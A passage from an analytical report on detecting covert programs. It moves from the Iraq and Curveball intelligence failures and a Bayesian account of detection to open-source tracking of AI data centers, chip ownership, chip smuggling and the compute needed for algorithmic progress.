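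Smithson argues that this disproved the conventional wisdom that inspections cannot work for biological weapons. It did, but under unusually favourable conditions. The inspectors had years to investigate and the right to go almost anywhere, which Iraq had accepted only after losing a war. The imports were also a better clue than most purchases, because a country needs a limited amount of growth medium for legitimate uses. The inspectors could therefore check whether Iraq's innocent explanations accounted for the amount it had imported.

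UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and did not return for almost four years. In October 2002, as war approached, American agencies summed up their views in a National Intelligence Estimate. *Iraq*, a chapter in the report of the presidential commission that later investigated the intelligence failure, lists the estimate's main claims. The agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons program and could have a device by the end of the decade. They also judged that it had biological weapons and mobile facilities for making more, and that it had resumed making chemical weapons and probably held up to 500 tonnes of them.

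Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and did not find the weapons or factories that American intelligence had pointed them to. The Nation's *Bush Threw Us a ‘Curveball’* notes that the inspectors had extraordinary access and turned out to be right. The United States and its allies invaded anyway in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which The New York Sun's *Libya May Be Hiding Germs, Chemicals, Report Warns* describes as commissioned by the CIA to find the weapons, found neither stockpiles nor an active program to make them. According to Koblentz, every American allegation about Iraq's biological weapons activities was wrong.

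### Curveball

In the late 1990s, American analysts said that Iraq could have biological weapons. The 2002 estimate said that it did have them, and that the program was larger and more advanced than before the Gulf War. The bipartisan WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) attributes the change partly to information about dual-use factories and to Iraq's failure to account for all its old stocks. The commission found that the most important factor was the report that Iraq had mobile production units, for which the agencies relied mainly on one Iraqi, code-named Curveball.

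Curveball arrived in Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) reconstructs what followed from declassified documents and memoirs. German intelligence interviewed him and passed its reports to the Pentagon's DIA, which passed them to the CIA. He spoke in English and Arabic, the Germans translated this into German, and the DIA translated it back into English. The Germans would not let the CIA meet him or read the original transcripts. Only one American, a DIA official, saw him before the war. That official worried that Curveball might be an alcoholic and was not sure he was who he claimed to be.

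Late in 2002, some CIA officers began to object. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the agency's European operations, asked the Germans about Curveball and, by his own account, heard that they had doubts. One of his senior officers, Margaret Henoch, put her concerns in an email. The weapons analysts defended Curveball. They had already used his reports in the October estimate, and Prados thinks this gave them a stake in his being right.

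On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented the mobile laboratories to the UN Security Council as fact. He had spent days at CIA headquarters with his staff and agency officers, checking each item in the speech. Drumheller says he telephoned George Tenet, the CIA director, the night before to warn him. Tenet remembers the call but not the warning, and both he and his deputy have denied knowing about the doubts at the time. In May 2003 the CIA and DIA announced that the mobile laboratories had been found, but the trailers they cited were not mobile laboratories. The CIA did not formally withdraw the source until June 2004.

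Analysts who changed their minds after the war also faced difficulties. In 2003 a CIA weapons analyst working in Iraq reported serious doubts about Curveball. Near the end of its Iraq chapter, the commission reports that two analysts who had questioned him lost their posts for "causing waves" (highlighted in Carnegie Endowment 2005).

### What the inquiries blamed

The commission concluded that the intelligence community was "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war ..." about Iraq's weapons, as Arms Control Association reports. It found that the agencies had collected little good information, made serious errors in analysing what they had, and failed to make clear how much of their analysis was assumption rather than evidence. The DIA had not even tried to check reporting from the source Curveball, which the commission called a major failure. The commission also criticised analysts for discounting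 early warnings about his behaviour and for tending to believe what fitted their theories. The Iraq Survey Group also had "severe doubts about the source's credibility", according to a Senate committee report that Prados recounts.

In Britain, a committee under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, examined the government's intelligence estimates and reported in July 2004. The Arms Control Association reports that it also found an over-reliance on questionable human sources. By then British intelligence had withdrawn several important claims as unreliable, including one that Iraq had recently produced biological agents, according to a summary from the Acronym Institute. Butler's committee also criticised the dossier that the government published in September 2002, which may have led readers to think the intelligence was fuller and firmer than it was (PBS, 2004). The dossier left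 out warnings about how thin the evidence was, so people who saw only its conclusions could not tell how weak the support for them was.

Both inquiries largely cleared political leaders of inventing or distorting the evidence. The Butler Review found that the government's judgments had gone to the "outer limits" of the intelligence but not beyond them, according to The Conversation's *Chilcot scolds Britain's intelligence community for its role in the Iraq war*. The American commission found no sign that the agencies had distorted their evidence. This is in tension with Montgomery's finding that policy explains most American overestimates. But an analyst who knows that the government is preparing for war, and has seen colleagues lose their posts for raising doubts, can feel pressure to support the case for war without being ordered to.

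### How one mistake leads to the next

Silberman attributed the agencies' error to assumptions left over from the 1991 war, according to RFE/RL. Those assumptions were reasonable at first, because inspectors in 1991 had found a nuclear program far larger than anyone had suspected, and Iraq lied about its biological weapons until 1995. After that, analysts took any gap in Iraq's accounts as a sign of concealment. Iraq could hardly prove that it had destroyed weapons for which it had few records. The more analysts believed in Iraq's skill at hiding weapons, the less they learned from failing to find any.

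The political scientist Cullen Nutt has proposed that this pattern is general, in a theory that Bakich (2019) sets out in *Article Review 119*. According to the theory, an agency that has recently missed a threat lowers its standard of proof and reaches firm conclusions sooner, while one that has recently raised a false alarm demands conclusive evidence. The theory applies only to major failures that both the agency and its government recognise as damaging.

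Nutt tested this on Libya and Syria. After failing to foresee the attacks of September 2001, the CIA put more people and money into tracking weapons programs and followed up even far-fetched leads. It pieced together Libya's dealings with A. Q. Khan's network, and in October 2003 the United States and Britain had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya seized. Israeli intelligence had missed the Libyan program entirely. Syria was already building its reactor when the Libyan program was exposed. The United States and Israel had much the same information about Syria, but the Israelis were quicker to suspect a nuclear project because they were embarrassed at having missed Libya's. The CIA, embarrassed over Iraq, held back until it saw photographs of the reactor's interior in 2007. Even then it expressed only low confidence that Syria had a weapons program. Vice President Dick Cheney pressed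 the agencies repeatedly, but they did not change their position.

Bakich finds the theory plausible but incomplete. On that theory, the attacks of 2001 should have made American analysts quick to see links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, but they were sceptical. Caution caused by a past mistake is also hard to distinguish from caution caused by weak evidence. Low confidence was defensible in Syria's case because nobody had found a reprocessing plant. Four episodes in two countries can't prove a general rule, but they suggest that the public should ask what an agency last got wrong before relying on its stated confidence.

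### What silence is worth: an illustration

A monitor's failure to detect a covert program is evidence that none exists only to the extent that it would have detected one. The following invented figures illustrate how much this matters.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 monitored countries have a covert program, and that a watcher wrongly raises an alarm about 5 percent of the other 900. The table compares a watcher who catches 80 percent of programs with one who catches 20 percent.

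| | Catches 80% | Catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Programs caught | 80 | 20 |
| Programs missed | 20 | 80 |
| False alarms | 45 | 45 |
| Innocent countries, no alarm | 855 | 855 |
| Chance of a program after silence | 20 of 875, about 2% | 80 of 935, about 9% |
| Chance of a program after an alarm | 80 of 125, or 64% | 20 of 65, about 31% |

Bayes' theorem gives the general rule for updating the probability that a program exists. If *p* is the initial probability, *d* the chance of detecting a program that exists and *f* the chance of a false alarm when there is none, the probability after no alarm is *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]. After an alarm, it is *pd* / [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*].

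If the better watcher raises no alarm, the probability falls from 10 percent to about 2 percent, which is reassuring. If the weaker one raises no alarm, it falls only to about 9 percent, which tells us little. An alarm from the weaker watcher triples the probability to about 30 percent, so the alarm is still more likely to be false than true. That is a good reason to investigate, but not to go to war.

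A second alarm helps a great deal if it is independent. Two such alarms from watchers who each catch 20 percent of programs would raise the probability that a program exists to 64 percent, as high as one alarm from the better watcher. Powell told the Security Council that other sources had corroborated the account of the mobile laboratories. Prados describes those sources as hearsay, and they turned out to add nothing. Reports count as only one alarm if they share an origin or if analysts accept them because they match the first one.

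Repeated silence has the same weakness, because a cover story that works one year usually works the next. If the weaker watcher had an independent chance of detection every year, ten years of silence would bring the probability down to about 2 percent. Western agencies failed to grasp the scale of Biopreparat for some fifteen years, and the later years of silence gave them hardly any new information because they kept missing it for the same reasons.

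A lack of reports is usually weak evidence that no secret laboratory work is under way. Outsiders would probably notice a gaseous diffusion plant, so if nobody has reported one, that is some evidence that none exists. They would probably not notice a weapon design team, a biological program inside a vaccine institute or a secret advance in AI algorithms, so a lack of reports should leave people about as worried as before. To learn more, outsiders would have to improve the odds of detection, for instance by getting inspectors or informants inside.

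The IAEA does not declare a country with only an ordinary safeguards agreement free of undeclared nuclear facilities, because its inspectors would have had little chance of finding any. If the country also has an Additional Protocol in force, the IAEA still waits until it has finished a wider evaluation. According to Baker, the IAEA's report for 2021 listed this evaluation as unfinished for 60 of the 132 countries with both agreements in force.

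## Observations of AI data centers and chips

A large AI data center should be easy to detect because it takes a year or more to build, uses as much electricity as a city and usually has rows of cooling equipment outside. Researchers now find and measure these sites using unclassified information. They also keep accounts of the world's AI chips, much as the IAEA does for uranium, though no treaty requires anyone to report chips or admit inspectors.

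### How Epoch AI measures a data center

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, runs a public database of large AI data centers. At launch, the database covered 13 American sites with about 15 percent of the AI compute delivered worldwide (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) put the database's share at roughly 27 percent for July 2026. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts it at 46 percent on 3 December, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. According to Epoch AI, the database now lists 99 sites.

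A search for a data center often starts with a news story, a company announcement or a social media post. The *New York Times*, for example, alerted Epoch AI to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. Epoch's researchers scanned satellite images of the county, found a large patch of freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Analysts found Natanz in much the same way, after an exile group had named it.

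Cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. The cooling equipment also indicates the size of the operation, because it has to remove the heat the computers give off. Epoch AI estimates the power available to the computers by calculating each cooling unit's approximate capacity from the number and size of its fans, multiplying by the number of units and subtracting an allowance for heat from other equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

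Epoch AI expects four out of five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The estimates fail if analysts misidentify the cooling equipment. Epoch's analysts once calculated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of chips.

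Permits can provide details that images do not show. American data centers normally need air quality permits because their diesel generators pollute the air, and the applications often include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six sources, whose estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147. But the plans described in permits can change, and many local governments do not put their permits online.

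Estimating compute from power involves more guesswork, because Epoch AI usually has no direct evidence of which chips a data center contains. It assumes the owner installed the types of chip it was buying about three months earlier, then calculates how many of them the available power could run.

Compute can be missing from the database without being hidden. Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and acknowledges that many sites below 100 megawatts are missing. The database's coverage tripled in thirteen months, which suggests that much of the missing compute was in places nobody had yet examined.

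### Ajman and Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which has also used satellite images to study a Chinese nuclear reactor, examined two data centers in detail. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that both sites differed from the public record.

In October 2024 the data center builder Khazna announced that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A free satellite image from the day before supports this. On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and images from late May and June show what look like concrete slabs still being laid. The steel frame was only nearing completion in August. FAS acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna had also promised to open the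 site by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the completion date for the first phase.

Elon Musk's company xAI, which SpaceX has since acquired, built the Colossus data center in Memphis. FAS reports that xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones. By July it had approval for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

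These cases are encouraging, but neither closely resembles a covert program. Khazna was exaggerating its progress, whereas a covert builder would want to understate it. Colossus was publicly known, and the photographs that exposed its turbines were taken from a chartered plane, which a foreign government could keep out of its airspace. FAS considers satellite images better for following construction at a known site than for finding an unknown one or judging what happens at a site after it opens.

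### Huawei's campus at Horinger

A data center campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is a better test of what outsiders can learn about a rival country. It belongs to Huawei, China's leading developer of AI chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) studies the campus using commercial satellite images, public documents and estimates of Huawei's chip sales.

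The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The northern buildings have few cooling towers, so they are unlikely to hold powerful AI chips, which need far more power in the same space than ordinary servers. Four buildings in the other zones have enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computers. Some images show water vapour over a cooling tower, or coloured "ghosts" on the fans that indicate movement. Cottier and Bye concluded from signs like these that three of the four buildings were running.

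They estimated that these three buildings held about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model. Together these have the capacity of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. At the time, that was about 7 percent of the estimated capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Even the top of the range would be 13 percent. These percentages use Epoch AI's estimate from then of 1.11 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2. Epoch AI has since raised that estimate to 1.48 million, which lowers Horinger's share to between 5 and 6 percent.

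It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that Horinger is much smaller than Colossus 2, although its exact number of chips is uncertain. This comparison is weaker evidence about China as a whole. After a broad search, Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, but a search of known data center hubs could miss a site elsewhere.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses images to date each stage of construction. Land clearing began in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. Analysts watching from the start would have had about twenty months' notice of the new capacity. Archived images make such a history easy to reconstruct later, but they give advance warning only if someone examines them at the time. Analysts had little trouble recognising the campus because Huawei's documents describe servers designed for large AI models.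 Analysts looking at the huge plant at Tarmiya had a picture but no similar documents to help them identify it.

### How small a site can outsiders find?

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), of the Existential Risk Observatory, studied how detection changes as sites get smaller. Their paper, *How to Catch a GPU*, is about international agreements that would limit AI development by controlling chips. To enforce one, monitors would have to find every unregistered site above some size. The table gives the paper's assessment for sites that nobody is trying to hide.

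| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What is visible from outside | Can outsiders find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Cooling equipment on a very large scale | Yes, in most cases |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual for a building this size | Mostly, chiefly by satellite |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Much harder |
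| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | Not by its appearance |

A data center's cooling equipment stops being conspicuous somewhere between 10,000 and 1,000 H100-equivalents. A site with 10,000 fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and a row of cooling towers stands out on a building that small. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A site with 1,000 needs no towers, and its chillers would look normal on a mid-sized office building.

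Electricity records are also better suited to finding large data centers than small ones. Data centers draw power steadily day and night, unlike most commercial buildings, though cryptocurrency mines and some factories do the same. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough to check one by one. A 0.1-megawatt site would be one of millions of commercial customers. Monitors would also need the utility company's cooperation, which a government with something to hide could block.

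The evidence for the 10-megawatt threshold is thin, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. It comes from a single open-source program, written by Joshua Clymer, that classifies satellite images. The program recognised every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. A program that could spot 40 percent of small sites would still miss four in a row about one time in eight. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the true threshold could well be lower. Intelligence agencies may also be able to detect smaller sites than this program can.

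Finding data centers across a whole country is also harder than recognising one in a chosen image. If a program wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, it would raise 1,000 false alarms in a country with a million large buildings. That is about as many as there are data centers above 10 megawatts in the world. Analysts would need other evidence to tell which of the flagged buildings were data centers.

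Less efficient chips make a site easier to detect because they need more power for the same amount of compute. By Epoch AI's figures, Colossus 2 has nearly 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt of electricity supplied to its computers, while Horinger has fewer than 500. A 10-megawatt site could therefore hold about 12,000 H100-equivalents with Colossus 2's American hardware but fewer than 5,000 with Horinger's Huawei hardware. As chips become more efficient, a site too small to detect will be able to hold more compute.

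All this assumes that nobody is deliberately hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that concealing 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 cannot be ruled out. They call this range very uncertain, partly because it is not publicly known how well intelligence agencies can combine their methods. Even a site at the top of the range would have less than a tenth of Colossus 2's compute. Whether a hidden site of that size would matter depends on how much compute algorithm research needs.

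### Counting chips

Monitors can also start from the factories and trace where all the chips went. Only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, and company accounts contain evidence of their sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses these accounts, analysts' figures and news reports to estimate how much of the world's stock of AI chips each owner holds.

Koopmanschap and Barten take a total of 20.2 million chips from this work, of which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million (78 percent) to particular companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China collectively, and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. These figures are probably H100-equivalents rather than individual chips, because Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) describes one million H100-equivalents as about 5 percent of its cumulative total, which implies a total of around 20 million.

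Most of the 4.5 million unaccounted-for chips are probably in ordinary data centers whose owners are too small for Epoch AI to list separately. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of them, leaving about a million untraced. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is very generous, since a cluster that large would require one owner to gather nearly all of these chips in one place.

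The calculation also depends on accurate records. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated its count of chips held by other owners by around a million H100-equivalents, about the amount that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unexplained. Nobody outside the companies can check the records against the actual chips, as inspectors can with uranium, so a discrepancy may be a secret cluster or an accounting error.

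The ownership of AI chips is better documented than their location. Epoch AI can name the owners of more than three quarters of the world's AI compute, but by its central estimate its database of sites covers less than half. A well-known company could therefore run an unlisted data center without leaving a gap in the ownership data, and the proposed limit of a million chips would not apply to that data center. Unlisted sites may matter more for takeoff monitoring than unknown owners, because the companies closest to automating AI research are large and already have access to enormous numbers of chips.

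OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in figures on AI chip ownership because they have rented most of their compute from cloud companies. Epoch AI counts those chips as belonging to Microsoft, Amazon, Google and other suppliers, so the ownership figures would not change if a cloud company moved a large block of chips from one customer to another.

### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have moved large numbers there. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute in the country. The 90 percent confidence interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

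The estimate starts from known cases. US prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company. Journalists reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's own checks found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. These two cases account for most of the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in public allegations. Courts have not yet tested most of these allegations, and some of the hardware may never have reached China.

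Epoch AI had to guess what share of smuggling is discovered to estimate a total from the known cases. It used a central figure of 25 percent and a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Fuhrmann and Tkach's list of covert nuclear plants also leaves out any that were never discovered. Epoch AI checked its estimate against a second one, based on the number of dealers selling banned chips inside China and how many each sold. The first method gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000. The agreement is reassuring, although both estimates rely heavily on investigative journalism and count some of the same chips.

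According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. UN inspectors could demand that Iraq explain its missing growth medium, but Epoch AI can only publish the gap and has no power to demand an explanation.

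Such totals are uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, earlier used a model to estimate that about 140,000 chips reached China in 2024 alone, but thought the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS, 2025).

Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 1.12 million for China appears to leave out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI added to its accounts only at the end of April 2026. A smuggled chip usually has a legitimate first buyer, so many smuggled chips were probably counted among the 3.36 million with other owners. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling is eight times the capacity it found at Horinger. A careful study of one of China's largest known sites can therefore miss most of the country's compute.

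Smuggling on this scale shows that hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents can cross a border illegally before outsiders can tell how many, which makes it harder to rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000. It does not imply a secret AI project of the same size, because the chips have probably spread among many users. Reporters found some dealers who sold a few dozen chips a month and others who handled orders of hundreds or thousands.

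### Capacity and use

A whole-technology loop would need many new buildings and chips, and outsiders have good baselines for both. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI also reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year since 2024. If AI sped up chip production and construction, these growth rates should rise.

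A rise in chip sales or data center construction would be an ambiguous sign of AI takeoff. Chip sales grew rapidly in 2023, when companies were rushing to buy hardware and AI systems did little AI research. A monitor who treated that growth as a sign of takeoff would have raised a false alarm. Outsiders would also need to know why sales or construction had accelerated.

Pictures are even less useful for detecting a software loop. Epoch AI notes that companies may use the data centers on its list to run experiments, train models or serve customers. It often cannot tell which company is using a site, or how much of it, because rental agreements are secret. Vapour over a cooling tower shows that computers are running, but not whether they are running thousands of automated experiments or doing other work.

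A data center's size is also a weaker clue to its purpose than Fordow's was, because one with a million H100-equivalents can be used for training and research as well as for serving many customers.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* estimates how much compute leading developers use for research, training and serving customers. But its estimates cover whole companies and do not show how the chips in a particular data center are used. If a company moved a fifth of its chips from serving customers to automated research, satellite images of its data centers could look the same.

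## Studies of AI progress that is hard to see from outside

Satellite images do not show how a company uses its chips, so whether outsiders can detect a secret project depends partly on how much hardware the research needs. A project that needed a hundred thousand chips would have to build a conspicuous facility, while one that needed eight could work in a rented office.

### How much hardware a new idea needs

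*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tries to measure how much computing power it takes to develop new AI techniques. Barnett read the technical reports on two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3, and on the earlier models they were built on, and listed 36 innovations that the developers had used. All 36 concern pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. For each innovation, he added up the operations needed to train every model in the original paper's experiments and worked out the speed of the hardware.

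The table gives five examples, with hardware converted to H100s at Barnett's rate.

| Innovation | Year | What it does | Operations | Hardware in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | The basic design of modern language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.08 |
| PTD-P | 2021 | Splits one training run across many chips | Negligible | 479 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | Performs a central step of the transformer faster | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
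| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | Divide compute between a larger model and more text | 1 × 10²³ | Unknown |
| Multi-head latent attention | 2024 | Cuts the memory a model needs for long texts | 1.6 × 10²³ | Unknown |

Barnett concluded that a limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a limit on total operations set at the amount used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model. By his figures, 18 of the 36 innovations took fewer than 10²¹ operations, which eight H100s could perform in about four days at 40 percent of their top speed. Nine of those 18 took almost none. Most of the nine are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so checking the results did not require training a whole model, though some needed a short test on a large cluster.

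Barnett asked whether governments could slow research by restricting compute, but his figures also matter for detection. Scher points out that eight H100s are more than an ordinary consumer owns but few enough to be "effectively undetectable". He knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world.

This result may not hold for current research. The 18 innovations that took the fewest operations all date from 2023 or earlier. Each of the eight from 2024 took more than 10²¹ operations, and seven took more than 6 × 10²², which would take eight H100s most of a year. Barnett also had hardware figures for only 23 innovations. The missing ones include nine of the eleven that took the most operations, so the share that fitted on eight H100s is probably lower than those figures suggest.

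Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the number of operations required grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). Hardware capacity grew about 2.1-fold a year. Computing power per dollar improves only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of this growth. If these trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ operations. A site with 1,000 H100s still looks much like an ordinary commercial building.

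The figures may underestimate or overestimate what a secret project would need. They cover only published successes, so they leave out failed experiments and most of the later work that confirmed an idea in larger models. But the researchers had plenty of compute and little reason to economise, so a project short of chips might manage with less. Barnett's list also excludes unpublished work at closed companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model improves by being rewarded for successful attempts. Companies now spend much more compute on this stage.

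### Why ideas have to be tested at scale

An idea that works in a small model may be useless in a large one, and some of the best ideas look poor until someone tries them at scale. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) measured how the benefit of an innovation changes with scale. They used the compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute an old method needs to reach some level of performance divided by the compute a new method needs to reach the same level. A gain of 2 means the new method needs half the compute. They call an innovation compute-independent if its gain is similar at every scale, and compute-dependent if most of the benefit appears only in large training runs.

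They then trained small language models of two sizes with and without several innovations. The compute-independent innovations together gave a gain of up to 3.5. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller models worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger ones. Tests on two sizes of small model cannot show what happens at the scale of a leading company, but the direction of the results fits the theory.

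Other evidence suggests that the compute-dependent ideas matter most. Scher cites a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that two changes accounted for 91 percent of the efficiency gains they could extrapolate to the largest models of the time. These were the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and the Chinchilla rule for dividing up compute. Most of the other innovations they tested gave small gains that did not grow with scale and together came to less than tenfold. Scher also notes that, according to people in the industry, many ideas that do well in small experiments scale badly.

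The transformer shows how these findings fit with Barnett's. Its inventors trained every model in their paper on a single machine with less than a tenth of the computing power of one H100. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that it was 20 to 50 times more efficient on the translation tasks in that paper, but they also cite work showing that LSTMs were more efficient at small scales. Someone monitoring large computers in 2017 would have missed the discovery and noticed only the much larger training runs that later showed its value.

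Early research can be too small to detect, but proving that an idea matters tends to require tests on hardware that outsiders have some chance of noticing. This is most useful for detecting a covert project that starts without a data center, since it would have to build, buy or rent one. It is much less useful for monitoring a leading AI company, which can run a large test in a known data center. A covert project could also avoid many of the tests by copying ideas that others had already proved.

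Scale dependence also affects the odds of a software loop. Some measured algorithmic progress came from applying old ideas to ever larger training runs, and roughly fixed hardware would limit this. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. With only 10²⁵ operations, they might be just 2.5 times as efficient.

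Davidson thinks the bias is small, but in his example correcting for it lowers the growth rate of efficiency by about a quarter. The same correction would reduce an estimated return to research effort of 1.2, the bottom of the range that Chan and colleagues cite, to about 0.9, and progress would then fade instead of accelerating. An estimate of 1.9 would still be well above 1 after the correction. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the real comparison, because only they have the data.

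### How fast algorithms are improving

Outside estimates of algorithmic progress have risen. Barnett cites a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who found that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability was falling about threefold a year. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. Davidson mentions rumours of tenfold annual gains inside companies.

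Outsiders cannot observe efficiency directly, so they estimate how capable a model is and how much compute its developer used, and attribute whatever the compute does not explain to better algorithms and data. If they overestimate the compute, they will underestimate how much the algorithms and data contributed. Overestimating compute by the same proportion every year would not affect the estimated growth rate, but if that proportion grew each year, algorithmic progress would look slower than it is.

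This method also misses some innovation. As chips become faster and companies link more of them together, engineers have to keep finding new ways to stop them from sitting idle. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, describes a company that does this well enough to use the same percentage of its chips' theoretical speed every year. An outsider would see more compute and no progress in algorithms, even though the company could not have used the new chips well without that engineering.

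### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

In early December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. He also wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities, though he still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

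A revised estimate of the hardware used to train Claude models is direct evidence that outsiders misread AI progress when they judge it by hardware. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of training compute, had guessed that one family of Claude models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, or the output of about 50,000 H100s. In a reply to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform*, Nesov cut the hardware estimate to about 25,000 H100s. Nesov had relied partly on Anthropic's prices, and had to change several assumptions at once to make the numbers fit.

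In early 2025, Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶-operation model but that future models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison, 2025). Nearly two years later, most of the company's new models were still below 10²⁶ operations.

About 29,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days at 40 percent of their peak speed. SpaceX's Colossus 2 could do the same in about two days. Researchers could not rule out a hidden data center the size of the 29,000-chip cluster. As with centrifuge plants, a monitor who looked only for the largest sites could miss one.

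The pseudonymous backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public, assuming that monitors could watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. Nesov replied that how bad the news is depends on how much compute dangerous capabilities require. If Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and methods have since become three times as efficient, a rival would still need 10²⁶ operations to match it.

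Kaplan's disclosure covers most models, and Nesov thinks the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, probably took more. The figure also covers only the training of each model, not the experiments through which Anthropic learned how to train it. It therefore shows that a company that already has the method can train a leading model with fairly little hardware, which is worrying if the method leaks. It gives little indication of how much hardware it took to develop the method.

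### Testing whether AI can do the research

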